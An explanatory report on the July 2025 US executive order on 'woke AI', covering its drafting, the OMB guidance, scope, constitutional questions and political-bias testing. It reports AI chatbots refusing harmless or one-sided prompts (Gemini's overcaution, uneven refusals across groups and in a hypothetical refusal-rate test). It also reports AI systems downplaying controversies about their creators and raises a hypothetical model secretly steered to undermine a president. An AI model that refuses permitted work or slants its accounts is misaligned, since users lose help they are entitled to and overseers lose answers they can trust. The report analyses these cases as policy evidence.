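# The July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government"

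## What the order responded to and who drafted it

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. It requires US federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles": truth-seeking, which concerns factual accuracy, and ideological neutrality, which concerns partisan judgments that developers deliberately build into a model. Companies can still sell other models to other customers.

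Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on an enormous body of text and generate answers to users' prompts in ordinary language. Developers can influence those answers by selecting the training material, by training the model further on examples of the behavior they want (called tuning), and by adding a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with whatever the user types. Complaints about "woke AI" are mostly about how developers use these methods.

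When the government buys goods and services under contract, it can ask for features that it would have far more trouble imposing by regulation, and a company that dislikes the terms can turn down the business. Section 1 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), relies on this difference. It says the government "should be hesitant to regulate" models in the private market but has an obligation regarding what it buys. Axios's *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) described the government as the technology industry's biggest buyer and noted that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had each just won Defense Department contracts worth up to $200 million.

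### The signing and the AI Action Plan

Trump signed the order at an event hosted by the Hill and Valley Forum and the All-In podcast, a business and technology show. David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", was one of the podcast's four hosts (Fortune, 2025). Trump told the audience that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". At the event, he also signed Executive Order 14318, which speeds up federal permits for data centers, and Executive Order 14320, which promotes exports of American AI.

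Earlier that day the White House had released *America's AI Action Plan*, a strategy document with more than 90 recommendations. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the policy archive AGORA's copy of the text, recommends that the government contract only with developers of "frontier" (the most capable) LLMs who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, treated the order as implementing this recommendation.

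The wording changed between the Plan and the order in ways that matter to vendors. The order's condition applies to the model that the agency buys, whereas the Plan's applies to the developer and its "systems" in general, so under the Plan a company could in principle lose federal business over a chatbot that it sells only to the public. Five days before the signing, *White House Prepares Executive Order Targeting 'Woke AI'* (Ramkumar and Linskey, 2025) cited people familiar with the draft and described a condition closer to the Plan's, under which AI companies with federal contracts would themselves have to be politically neutral. The order also omits the word "frontier" and replaces the reference to "top-down" bias with a rule against intentionally encoding partisan judgments, except those that the user asks for or can readily see.

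The two documents also differ in force. The order uses "shall" throughout. Dean Ball, who wrote most of the Plan as an adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Statecraft in *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that the Plan was a "should" document with no "shalls".

The order does not include two neighboring recommendations from the Plan. One was for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to delete references to misinformation, DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) and climate change from its framework for managing AI risk. CSET observed that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The other was to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

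The administration had used similar language in Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, which commissioned the Plan and called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", as The Stack noted. Legally, though, the July order builds on Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in federal agencies, which Trump issued in December 2020, during his first term.

### The three examples in section 1

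Section 1 of the order justifies the policy with three examples of AI misbehavior, without naming the products involved. All three match public incidents from February 2024 involving Google's Gemini chatbot.

The order's best-known example concerns a model that changed the race or sex of "the Pope, the Founding Fathers, and Vikings". In early February 2024, Google let Gemini create images of people. Users soon posted pictures of Black and Asian men as Founding Fathers and of ethnically diverse Vikings (Michigan Public, 2025). *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (Axios, 2024) describes other pictures that showed female popes and Black men in Nazi uniforms. Google switched the feature off.

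On February 23, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained what had gone wrong in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Image generators pick up stereotypes from their training data, and Google had tuned Gemini to counteract them. Raghavan gave the example of a user who asks for a picture of football players and may well want to see a range of people. He said that the tuning failed to account for requests where a range of people would clearly be inappropriate, and that the model became so cautious over time that it refused harmless prompts.

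The order gives a different cause: the model "was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". This partly agrees with Google's account, since Google did set out to diversify the pictures and accuracy did suffer. But Raghavan denied that the company had chosen to sacrifice accuracy for diversity, and wrote that a prompt about a particular historical setting should get an accurate picture.

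The word "trained" is doubtful too. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* reported that the chatbot rewrote users' prompts to make the results more diverse. In a Lawfare podcast, Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta's *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor who has since joined Anthropic, blamed a clumsy system prompt. On either account, much of the fault lay in instructions that Google had added on top of the model and could replace without retraining it. The pictures in the order's lead example came from Imagen 2, a separate image generator. The order defines an LLM by its natural-language responses, so its definition does not squarely cover Imagen 2.

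The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a Trump adviser, went further than the order. "It's 100% intentional," he said on a podcast in December 2024, according to *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, an Associated Press story carried by Value the Markets. He described an "override" under which everybody has to be Black, and said large teams at the companies write such policies down and encode them. Google's own account supports the claim that employees deliberately steered the output. But a literal rule that everybody has to be Black does not fit pictures of Asian Founding Fathers, and the quoted remarks contain no evidence for the stronger charge that somebody at Google wanted a Black George Washington.

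Raghavan was writing a corporate apology and had reasons to call what happened an accident. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, conceded somewhat more in a memo to employees. He wrote that some responses had "shown bias" and that this was "completely unacceptable", according to 9to5Google's *Sundar Pichai addresses Gemini's 'unacceptable' errors and 'at scale' fixes*. A week after Google's apology, Axios found that Meta's image tool made similar historical errors. This looks more like a common industry fix that went too far than one company's project, though a critic who shares Andreessen's view could answer that the two companies had the same agenda.

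In the next example, "another AI model" would not produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other groups. Fox journalists documented this behavior in Gemini. Fox Business reported in *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* that the chatbot introduced the idea of celebrating achievement. When the testers asked for a picture of a Black person, it instead offered images that "celebrate the diversity and achievement of Black people". When they asked for the equivalent for white people, Gemini said it was "hesitant" because media representation had historically favored them. It complied for Native Americans and Asians.

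Fox Business's *Racial bias in artificial intelligence*, a follow-up test of four chatbots, makes it less clear which system "another AI model" refers to. Microsoft's Copilot also failed only when the request was about white people, returning a message that the prompt was too vague. ChatGPT returned a picture of planets, books and paintbrushes around a DNA helix, with no people in it. Meta AI complied with the picture request but would not list significant white Americans. The phrase could therefore refer to Copilot, or the drafters may have counted Gemini twice. These were small tests of systems whose answers vary from one user to the next, as Fox acknowledged. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government*, omits this example but includes the other two.

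The last example is an answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. A user on X had asked Gemini whether it would be acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a prominent transgender woman, to prevent such an event. The reply began with "No", but the fuller version in Pinkvilla's *Elon Musk Attacks Google Over Gemini AI's Response On Misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* also described the question as complex, with no easy answer. Musk called the episode alarming and argued that the only workable approach to AI safety was to be "maximally truth-seeking". The order's first principle is also called "truth-seeking", but none of the participants who have described the drafting traces the term to Musk.

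Musk's own chatbot, Grok, which he promotes as an anti-woke alternative, gave almost the same reply. Daily Dot (2024) reported that it told one user that nobody should misgender Jenner "to stop a nuclear apocalypse or for any other reason". Musk presumably did not want that result, so a model can evidently give such an answer without its developer intending it, perhaps because it absorbed the answer from training text or the output of other chatbots. The nuclear-apocalypse answer is therefore weak evidence under a neutrality principle that depends on what developers *intentionally* encode. The diversified images are much better evidence of intent because Google admitted the steering.

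All of these incidents involved consumer products, some seventeen months before the signing. None involved a model at work in a federal agency.

### Sacks, Rufo and the other drafters

Axios credited the order's design to Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI policy. Both came from venture capital, Krishnan from Andreessen's firm. Complaints about liberal chatbots had circulated for some time among the investors who backed Trump in 2024. Asked for specifics on a call with reporters on signing day, Sacks replied that "really DEI is the main one".

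Sacks also credited an outsider, Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist who had campaigned against critical race theory and DEI programs. When colleagues asked how to define "woke", Sacks wrote on X, "there's only one person to call: Chris Rufo".

City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, published a first-person account in the week of the signing. Rufo almost certainly wrote it, since the narrator describes receiving the request that Sacks mentioned. According to the account, Sacks had contacted the narrator several weeks earlier to ask how to define "woke AI" and which principles would keep the government from buying it.

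The account then argues that AI companies select values and write them into documents with names like "constitution" or "alignment principles", and that these values shape what their chatbots produce. The main example is Anthropic, whose published constitution draws on the United Nations' declaration of human rights and, on the author's reading, on critical race theory. On this reasoning, every developer must choose some values, and a customer as large as the federal government can influence which ones.

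If no model is free of values, then somebody has to choose the values of a "neutral" model too, a difficulty the article does not address. The article ends by praising models "aligned with America's national interests", a criterion that appears nowhere in the order.

How much of the text Rufo wrote is unknown. Sacks said that he consulted Rufo about a definition, and Rufo claims to have worked with officials "to define the problem", but neither attributes a particular sentence to Rufo. Section 1 of the order shares some vocabulary with his City Journal article, including "transgenderism" and critical race theory, so it is reasonable to guess that he influenced that section.

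Ball, who has given the fullest account from inside the government, told Statecraft that the White House ran an interagency review for every order that accompanied the Plan. In such a review, White House staff send a draft to the agencies that would have to carry it out, the agencies send back changes, and whoever "holds the pen" decides between conflicting requests. Many more people than Sacks, Krishnan and Rufo therefore had a chance to alter the wording. Ball's own role in this order is unclear. *Dean Ball*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, which tracks officials' industry ties, names him as the main architect of the data center and export orders but does not credit him with this one.

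In August 2025, on his last day in the job, Ball discussed the order's purpose on the same Lawfare podcast (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, *Navigating AI Policy*, 2025). He shared the worry about political bias and said it had helped draw him into AI policy. But he described the aim as transparency about how companies handle value-laden questions, and said officials were not trying to define truth or to police what a company's model tells a private citizen. He gave the example of an advanced model that someone had programmed to undermine the sitting president, too subtly for anyone to notice. A government has an obvious interest in knowing whether a system it buys has been programmed this way.

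Two people who worked on the order describe its ambitions differently. Ball says it covers only government purchases because officials felt that was as far as their power went. The City Journal author expects the purchasing requirements to "profoundly influence the future of artificial intelligence" well beyond government. The text is limited in the way Ball describes, but nothing in it prevents the wider effect.

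### The purpose section and the operative sections

The order has five sections, and the change of tone after the opening one is abrupt. Section 1, the statement of purpose, calls DEI "one of the most pervasive and destructive" of the ideologies that can distort AI, and "an existential threat to reliable AI". In the AI context, it continues, DEI includes:

- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex;
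- manipulating racial or sexual representation in a model's output;
- incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism;
- discriminating on the basis of race or sex.

Section 2 defines "agency", "agency head", "LLM" and "national security system". It does not define "DEI" or "woke", and "woke" appears only in the order's title. Section 3 states the two principles, section 4 assigns tasks to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the agencies, and section 5 contains standard legal provisions.

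Rozenshtein found the contrast so sharp that he suspected two different authors. He told Frazier and DiResta that the later sections read almost as if someone had written them to "quarantine" the first. He theorized that section 1 satisfied a political audience, and that whoever drafted the binding provisions then set it aside and made a more good-faith attempt to address a perceived problem. DiResta, a Georgetown researcher, compared the break to "ignore all prior instructions", which people type to make a chatbot discard its earlier directions. Rozenshtein stressed that he had no inside information. When he put the theory to Ball, Ball replied "in some ways sure" and said the internal discussions had been nuanced throughout.

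A binding principle in section 3 forbids models to manipulate responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" without defining DEI, so an official who wants to know what the term means will find only the list in section 1. The City Journal account uses that list to describe the models that Washington will refuse to buy. If the list is used as a test, a chatbot that explains what scholars mean by systemic racism might fail for "incorporating" the concept, yet easily pass section 3 for answering a factual question truthfully.

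The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected on signing day that a demand for neutrality was an "impossible, vague standard", which the administration could use for its own ideological ends. The order gave OMB 120 days to write guidance on applying the standard.

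## Which purchases the order covers

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Memorandum M-26-04), on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. The memo gives most of the detail about which purchases the order covers. To classify a purchase, an official has to ask whether the buyer is an "agency", whether it is procuring something, whether the product is an LLM, and whether an exception applies.

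### Buyers, purchases and products

The Federal Register text of the order defines "agency" by reference to existing statutes, and OMB copied the definition into the memo. The definition covers executive departments, such as Veterans Affairs; the military departments (Army, Navy and Air Force); independent establishments, such as the Social Security Administration; and corporations that the government wholly owns, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority. It excludes Congress and the courts, and it also excludes the Postal Service, which the statute on independent establishments exempts by name. State and local governments are excluded too, even when they spend federal money.

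The order tells agency heads to "procure only" LLMs that follow the two principles, so the duty begins with a purchase. Neither the order nor OMB's memo mentions grants. Once an agency procures an LLM, the memo applies however the agency deploys, modifies or uses it. The memo also covers LLMs bought through a reseller, though OMB concedes that a reseller may know less about the model than its developer does. It covers LLMs that are one component of a larger software product too, but there OMB expects agencies to use some judgment about which principle matters. OMB suggests that truth-seeking will probably be more relevant than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

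The order defines an LLM as a generative AI model trained on "vast, diverse datasets" that enable it to answer user prompts in natural language. A model that only assigns fraud scores to tax returns is not generative, so it does not qualify. It is less clear whether a small language model trained on a narrow collection of texts qualifies, since neither document explains how much data is "vast".

The definition also leaves out pure image generators, which is odd given that two of the order's three examples of woke AI concern images. Section 4(a)(iv) required OMB to specify factors for deciding whether to apply the principles to other kinds of AI model, which could have narrowed the gap. Under the heading "applicability factors", the memo mostly describes paperwork and gives little help with that decision. Agencies that buy image, voice or "multimodal" tools must use the guidance to shape their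 documentation requests "where practicable". An agency may choose to apply the full requirements to such a tool, and must then write them into the contract. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), found this flexibility notable because the order had specifically criticized image output.

Many chatbots now produce both text and images. A single model that produces both meets the order's definition of an LLM, and the neutrality principle applies to "an LLM's outputs" without limiting them to text. If the chatbot instead sends image requests to a separate model, as Gemini did in 2024, the binding rule may cover only the text model.

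### National security systems

The order directed OMB to "make exceptions as appropriate for the use of LLMs in national security systems". OMB could have exempted only some uses, but it exempted all of these systems. Its memo encourages agencies to apply the memo to them "to the extent practicable" but does not require it.

The exemption depends on the information system in which the LLM runs. Under the statute that both documents cite, 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6), a system qualifies if its function or use:

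- involves intelligence activities;
- involves cryptologic work related to national security;
- involves command and control of military forces;
- involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon; or
- is critical to the direct fulfillment of a military or intelligence mission, unless the system is for routine administration such as payroll, logistics or personnel management.

A system also qualifies if special procedures protect it at all times because it holds classified information.

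The Army therefore has to follow the memo when it buys a chatbot to answer soldiers' questions about leave on an ordinary network, but not when it buys the same model to help analysts read intercepted messages. Before OMB acted, the Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) called the exception "malleable" and said it was unclear how it would be interpreted. The statutory definition leaves less room for interpretation than that suggests, but a department that buys one model for use on both kinds of network still has to decide how to write the contract.

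The exception for national security systems exists only in OMB's guidance, which expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The order has no expiry date, and its clause requiring agencies to "procure only" compliant models does not mention these systems. If the guidance lapsed without a replacement, it would be unclear whether the clause applied to them.

### The Pentagon's rule on ideological tuning

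The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, also has its own rule. An AI strategy that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on January 9, 2026, forbids the department to "employ AI models which incorporate ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with their ability to give objectively truthful responses (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth gave the Chief Digital and AI Office 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion in procurement.

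The strategy has no exemption for national security systems, and one of the projects it launches, GenAI.mil, is meant to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models "at all classification levels". An LLM in a classified military system can therefore be exempt from the memo but subject to Hegseth's rule.

The strategy's rule is also wider than the order in other ways. Because it uses the word "employ", it covers models that the department builds or downloads without buying anything, and its term "AI models" includes image generators. Unlike the order, the strategy makes no exception for encoded judgments that users can readily see. But it prohibits only tuning that interferes with truthful answers, so a model with an obvious political slant on questions of value might pass. It does not define "ideological".

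Objectivity is likely to be hardest to measure in the systems that OMB exempted. A critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targeting priorities. The Pentagon may also have applied the policy unevenly at first. An opinion article in Defense One (2026) argued in March that xAI's Grok was entering classified systems and the Pentagon had not tried to make it more neutral, even though its answers had shifted toward Elon Musk's political beliefs. In October the Pentagon issued procurement guidance on the order's two principles, as Harper reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026).

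The strategy binds only Hegseth's department, which includes the National Security Agency but not the CIA. The CIA's intelligence systems are therefore subject only to OMB's encouragement.

### Free models, contractors' tools and models built in-house

The OMB memo does not require agencies to apply its terms to LLMs that they acquire under a free, open-source license, though they should still check such a model against the two principles before using it. The exemption may not cover every model that is free to download, because some companies attach licenses that restrict use, and many people would not call those licenses open source. If an agency pays a cloud company to run a free model, it is buying a service, and OMB does not address whether the exemption still applies.

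OMB also excludes AI that a contractor uses "incidentally" and "for administrative purposes". Its example is a tool that the contractor chooses to use when the contract neither directs nor requires it. The exclusion fits a builder who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails, but it is harder to apply to a consulting firm that uses one to draft a policy report. The firm's use is optional, as in OMB's example, but it is hard to call administrative because the report is what the agency is paying for.

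An agency that develops its own model has no vendor to hold to the requirements, but OMB expects the agency to keep records of how it trained and evaluated the model, what controls it built in, and how it handles user feedback. If the agency modifies an LLM it bought, the memo still applies to the original purchase.

The memo also does not cover regulating private AI use, examining an AI product because its provider is under investigation, or developing general standards for testing AI. These exclusions rarely affect a buyer.

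The following table applies all of this to five cases.

| Case | Result | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| A federal benefits office buys a chatbot to answer claimants' questions | The order and memo apply in full. OMB adds that agencies may want extra documentation for a model that faces the public. | A state office that runs a federally funded program is not an "agency". |
| A department buys an image generator | The binding rule does not apply. The department uses the memo to shape its documentation requests where practicable. | The same model also answers in text, or the department decides to apply the full requirements. |
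| An agency downloads an open-source model for free | The memo's requirements do not apply, but the agency should check the model before use. | The agency pays a company to supply or run the model, or the license is not really open source. |
| A contractor's staff use a writing assistant for their own correspondence | The memo does not apply. | The contract calls for the assistant, or the contractor cannot do the work without it. |
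| An LLM runs inside an intelligence system | The memo does not apply, though OMB encourages the agency to follow it. Hegseth's rule applies if the system belongs to his department. | The agency also uses the model in an ordinary personnel system, where the memo applies. |

### The First Amendment argument

The order's main legal defense is that it covers only federal purchases. The First Amendment bars the government from passing laws against particular kinds of speech, but according to MLex's analysis of the order, the government may send a message through its spending. The dispute is over whether a condition on federal purchases affects only those purchases.

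The Brennan Center argued that the order's effects will reach beyond federal purchases, because a company that filters, instructs or retrains a model to satisfy the government also changes the applications others build on it. A college student researching climate change with ChatGPT would probably get answers much like those an Environmental Protection Agency employee gets. The Center was most worried about informal pressure. If a chatbot's answer offended the administration and went viral, officials could threaten the company's contracts until it changed the model, which might amount to penalizing the company for its viewpoint. The Center cited as a precedent Amazon's 2019 lawsuit, which alleged that the first Trump administration had steered a $10 billion cloud contract to Microsoft out of hostility to Jeff Bezos. A court dismissed the suit after the Pentagon drew up a new contract and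 gave Amazon part of it, so the case did not settle the question.

Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology raised a different objection in a Washington Post article that Jewish World Review reprinted. He said the order is not neutral because it rules out certain left-leaning viewpoints but no right-leaning ones. He thought the risk of a First Amendment challenge would depend on how the government carried out the order. OMB has since made the rule a little easier to defend on this point by dropping the words "such as DEI" from its version of the neutrality principle.

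Alan Rozenshtein judged the order "likely constitutional" in a Lawfare article excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025). In the podcast with Frazier and colleagues, he argued that the government may express a viewpoint when it speaks and, by extension, may prefer one product over another for its own use. He relied on *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, rules that barred federally funded family-planning projects from counseling patients about abortion, because the government did not have to pay for that advice even though doctors had a right to give it.

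Rozenshtein acknowledged that other cases limit this power and mentioned two. In *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), the Court struck down a rule that barred federally funded legal-aid lawyers from challenging welfare laws on behalf of their clients. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In the 2013 opinion, the Court distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the funded program.

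The order does well on that test, because a company can sell one model to the government and what Rozenshtein called "WokeGPT" to everybody else. The earlier draft, which would have required contractors themselves to be politically neutral, would have been much harder to defend. The government's position is arguably stronger here than in any of the three cases, since an agency that buys software for its own staff is choosing a tool, while those cases all concerned grants to people who spoke to patients, clients or the public.

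The order also lets vendors comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing material such as a system prompt, which raises a separate compelled-speech issue. Rozenshtein pointed to *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which allows the government to require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information. The text of a system prompt is a matter of fact, and a buyer has an obvious reason to ask for it.

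He conceded to the critics that if the order had "huge spillover effects" on how models communicate with the general public, somebody could bring a First Amendment argument based on those effects. He doubted the order would have such effects, because a vendor can disclose its system prompt without changing it, or write a separate one for government customers at little cost, while removing an ideology from the underlying model would be very difficult.

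The two sides agree on more of the law than first appears and differ mainly in how they expect vendors to behave. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, suggested that the Pentagon's demands may lead companies either to maintain separate government products or to build the objectivity benchmarks into their models. Separate products would leave the public's chatbots unchanged, while building the benchmarks into the models would extend the order's effects to the public, as the critics predict. The City Journal author expected the order to have influence well beyond government and welcomed its "powerful incentives for developers".

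A challenge to the order's text alone looks weak. A vendor would have a better case if it could show that officials had punished one political slant and tolerated another. A coalition of civil society groups warned OMB that buying or deploying Grok violates the order, and Lawfare later published an article by a coalition member. The coalition cannot enforce that view through the order because, under section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. That clause would not stop a company from suing under the Constitution.

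No court is known to have ruled on the order as of early December 2026. The closest decision concerns Anthropic, which had insisted on limits to what its model Claude could do for the military. On August 27, 2026, a federal judge permanently barred the administration from enforcing rules aimed at cutting the company off from the government, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. The judge found that the administration had punished the company for protected speech, specifically its criticism of the Pentagon's views on AI use, according to Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The ruling supports the Brennan Center's point about retaliation, but it does not prevent an agency from specifying the features it wants in a model.

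The D.C. Circuit has decided a parallel case, apparently in the Pentagon's favor. Seventeen former US officials asked the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026).

Another case tests a different executive order, which requires contractors to disavow "racially discriminatory DEI activities". Academic and minority trade associations challenged it on free-speech grounds in April, according to National Law Review's *Legal Challenge Mounted to New Anti-DEI Executive Order Targeting Federal Contractors* (2026). In October a Maryland federal judge refused to block it, finding that the challengers had not shown a likely free-speech violation (Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*). That order regulates what contractors do, so a rule about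 the product they deliver should be easier to defend. However, the ruling is only preliminary, and it concerns a ban on discriminatory conduct rather than a rule about what a chatbot says.

Rozenshtein predicted in 2025 that nobody would challenge the order, because a big AI company would not want to sue a customer it hoped to sell an enormous system to. Anthropic did sue the government, but over an attempt to exclude the company from all federal business.

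## How to judge a model against the two principles

The order requires an LLM to be "developed in accordance with" the two principles, so an official has to examine both a chatbot's answers and what its developer did to shape them. Good evidence about the answers can be poor evidence about the developer's actions, and vice versa.

### The wording of the principles

The truth-seeking principle, as published in the Federal Register, requires an LLM to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". The LLM must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is ...". The principle covers a question about when the Social Security Act became law but not a request for a campaign speech, so it allows the model to write a one-sided speech. Requests for analysis are harder to judge.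 If somebody asks whether a tariff will raise prices and the evidence is mixed, the model has to acknowledge the uncertainty.

The truth-seeking principle does not depend on intent, so a model that gets a date wrong by accident has still failed to be truthful. Every LLM makes some errors, so no product could meet the principle if it were read literally. Section 4(a)(i) makes the standard somewhat less strict by requiring OMB to "account for technical limitations", but OMB's memo does not set an acceptable error rate.

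The ideological neutrality principle has one sentence about models and one about developers. LLMs must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not "manipulate responses" to favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by" or "readily accessible" to the user.

The rule for developers is the narrower of the two. A slant that a model absorbed from its training text does not break it, because nobody encoded the slant on purpose. A model can also write a socialist critique of a budget bill if the user asks for one. A developer can even build in a judgment deliberately if users can readily find out about it. The order does not define "readily accessible", but a link in the chat window would presumably be enough, while a document in a contracting officer's files probably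 would not.

The rule for models contains no such exceptions, although the word "manipulate" suggests some purpose. Suppose a vendor publishes a system prompt that tells its chatbot to promote DEI programs. The vendor has complied with the rule for developers, since anyone can read the instruction, but the chatbot still favors the one dogma that the order names. The chatbot could still pass if the sentence about developers explains what neutrality means instead of setting a separate test. Section 4(a)(ii) gives this lenient reading some support, because it describes the neutrality principle as including a requirement to "be transparent about ideological judgments".

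The Office of Management and Budget's memo repeats both principles almost word for word but drops the phrase "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) noted that the word "woke" appears in the memo only in the order's title, and compared the guidance to the government's treatment of high-risk contracts. The memo does not amend the order, which still names DEI. Dropping the phrase also does not widen the rule much, because DEI was only an example and a model tuned toward a conservative dogma would have broken the original wording too.

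### Compliance by disclosure

Section 4(a)(ii) required OMB to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. OMB was to avoid demanding model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, or other sensitive technical data "where practicable". Disclosure applies only to the neutrality principle, so a vendor cannot use it to make up for false answers. Section 4(a)(iii) also required OMB to avoid "over-prescription" and give vendors latitude to comply in different ways.

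A specification is a developer's document describing how its model should behave. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes several commitments from such documents. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids steering users through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", and Anthropic's constitution for Claude says it should be "unbiased and even-handed". Finke and Casper also found that some AI systems downplay controversies about their own creators, so an official cannot assume that a model follows its specification. A test that only compares how a model treats the political left and right can easily miss that kind of favoritism.

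*Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system prompts that also examines OMB's memo, makes a similar criticism of disclosed prompts. A prompt can appear to comply with a principle while the model's behavior varies with the phrasing of a question, the length of a conversation or other instructions added to it. The paper calls this a "compliance illusion". It contrasts the memo with the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which evaluators should receive the system prompt along with the rest of the model's specification. OMB does not explain how an agency should test what a prompt does. Neither framework requires a log of changes, so a disclosure can soon be out of date. OMB does, however, suggest that agencies consider asking for updates when a vendor adds features.

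The criticism is strongest when an agency wants to predict a model's answers. For the rule about developers, a system prompt is better evidence than the paper acknowledges, because an instruction to favor one party would show what the developer intended even if the model often failed to follow it. A prompt without such an instruction proves much less, since the developer could produce the same slant through tuning.

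### The documents a vendor supplies

OMB requires agencies to obtain enough information to decide whether an LLM complies, and sets two levels of documentation. Agencies must request four things from every vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses;
- a model, system or data card, a summary that often covers training, known risks and test scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
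- a way for users to send the vendor feedback about outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

The system prompt belongs to the enhanced level rather than this list, although the order mentions it first among the documents a vendor can disclose. An agency can request the enhanced level if its planned use calls for more assurance. It can then ask what the developer did in training to make answers factual, which outputs the safety filters block, and how testers tried to provoke biased answers (red teaming). It can also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, scores on both ambiguous and straightforward questions, and details of any controls a reseller added.

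An agency can use two of the enhanced requests to ask which training took place abroad and which changes the vendor made to comply with rules from any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". That phrase covers American states as well as foreign governments, so a vendor that altered its chatbot to satisfy a California law might have to list the change.

### A worked prompt-pair test

OMB gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a bias evaluation. The tester writes two mirrored requests, such as one for an essay in favor of stricter gun laws and one for an essay in favor of looser laws, and compares the responses. In a hypothetical test, an agency runs 200 pairs and counts refusals.

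| Side of the pair | Requests | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| Right-leaning | 200 | 30 | 15% |

The model refuses right-leaning requests two and a half times as often as left-leaning ones. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because one this wide would appear in fewer than 1 in 100 such tests if the model were equally likely to refuse either side.

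The table shows that the output is uneven, but not why. The developer may have told the model to avoid conservative arguments. A safety filter aimed at threats may instead react to words that are more common in the right-leaning requests, or the model may have picked up the habit from its training text. The agency may also have written pairs that do not mirror each other. To learn about intent, the official would have to ask for the filter rules, the system prompt and the tuning guidelines.

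A fuller test has to grade the quality of the answers as well as count refusals, because a model could refuse 12 requests on each side and still write detailed essays for one side and a few weak bullet points for the other.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of this broader kind within four months of the signing. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) linked OpenAI's results to the order and noted that it was still unclear how companies could comply.

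OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, worded from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. The models were least objective when answering charged liberal prompts.

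The reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not get a perfect score of zero, so an agency that required one would reject them. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's responses have nothing to do with politics, so that figure is weak evidence of how the model handles political questions.

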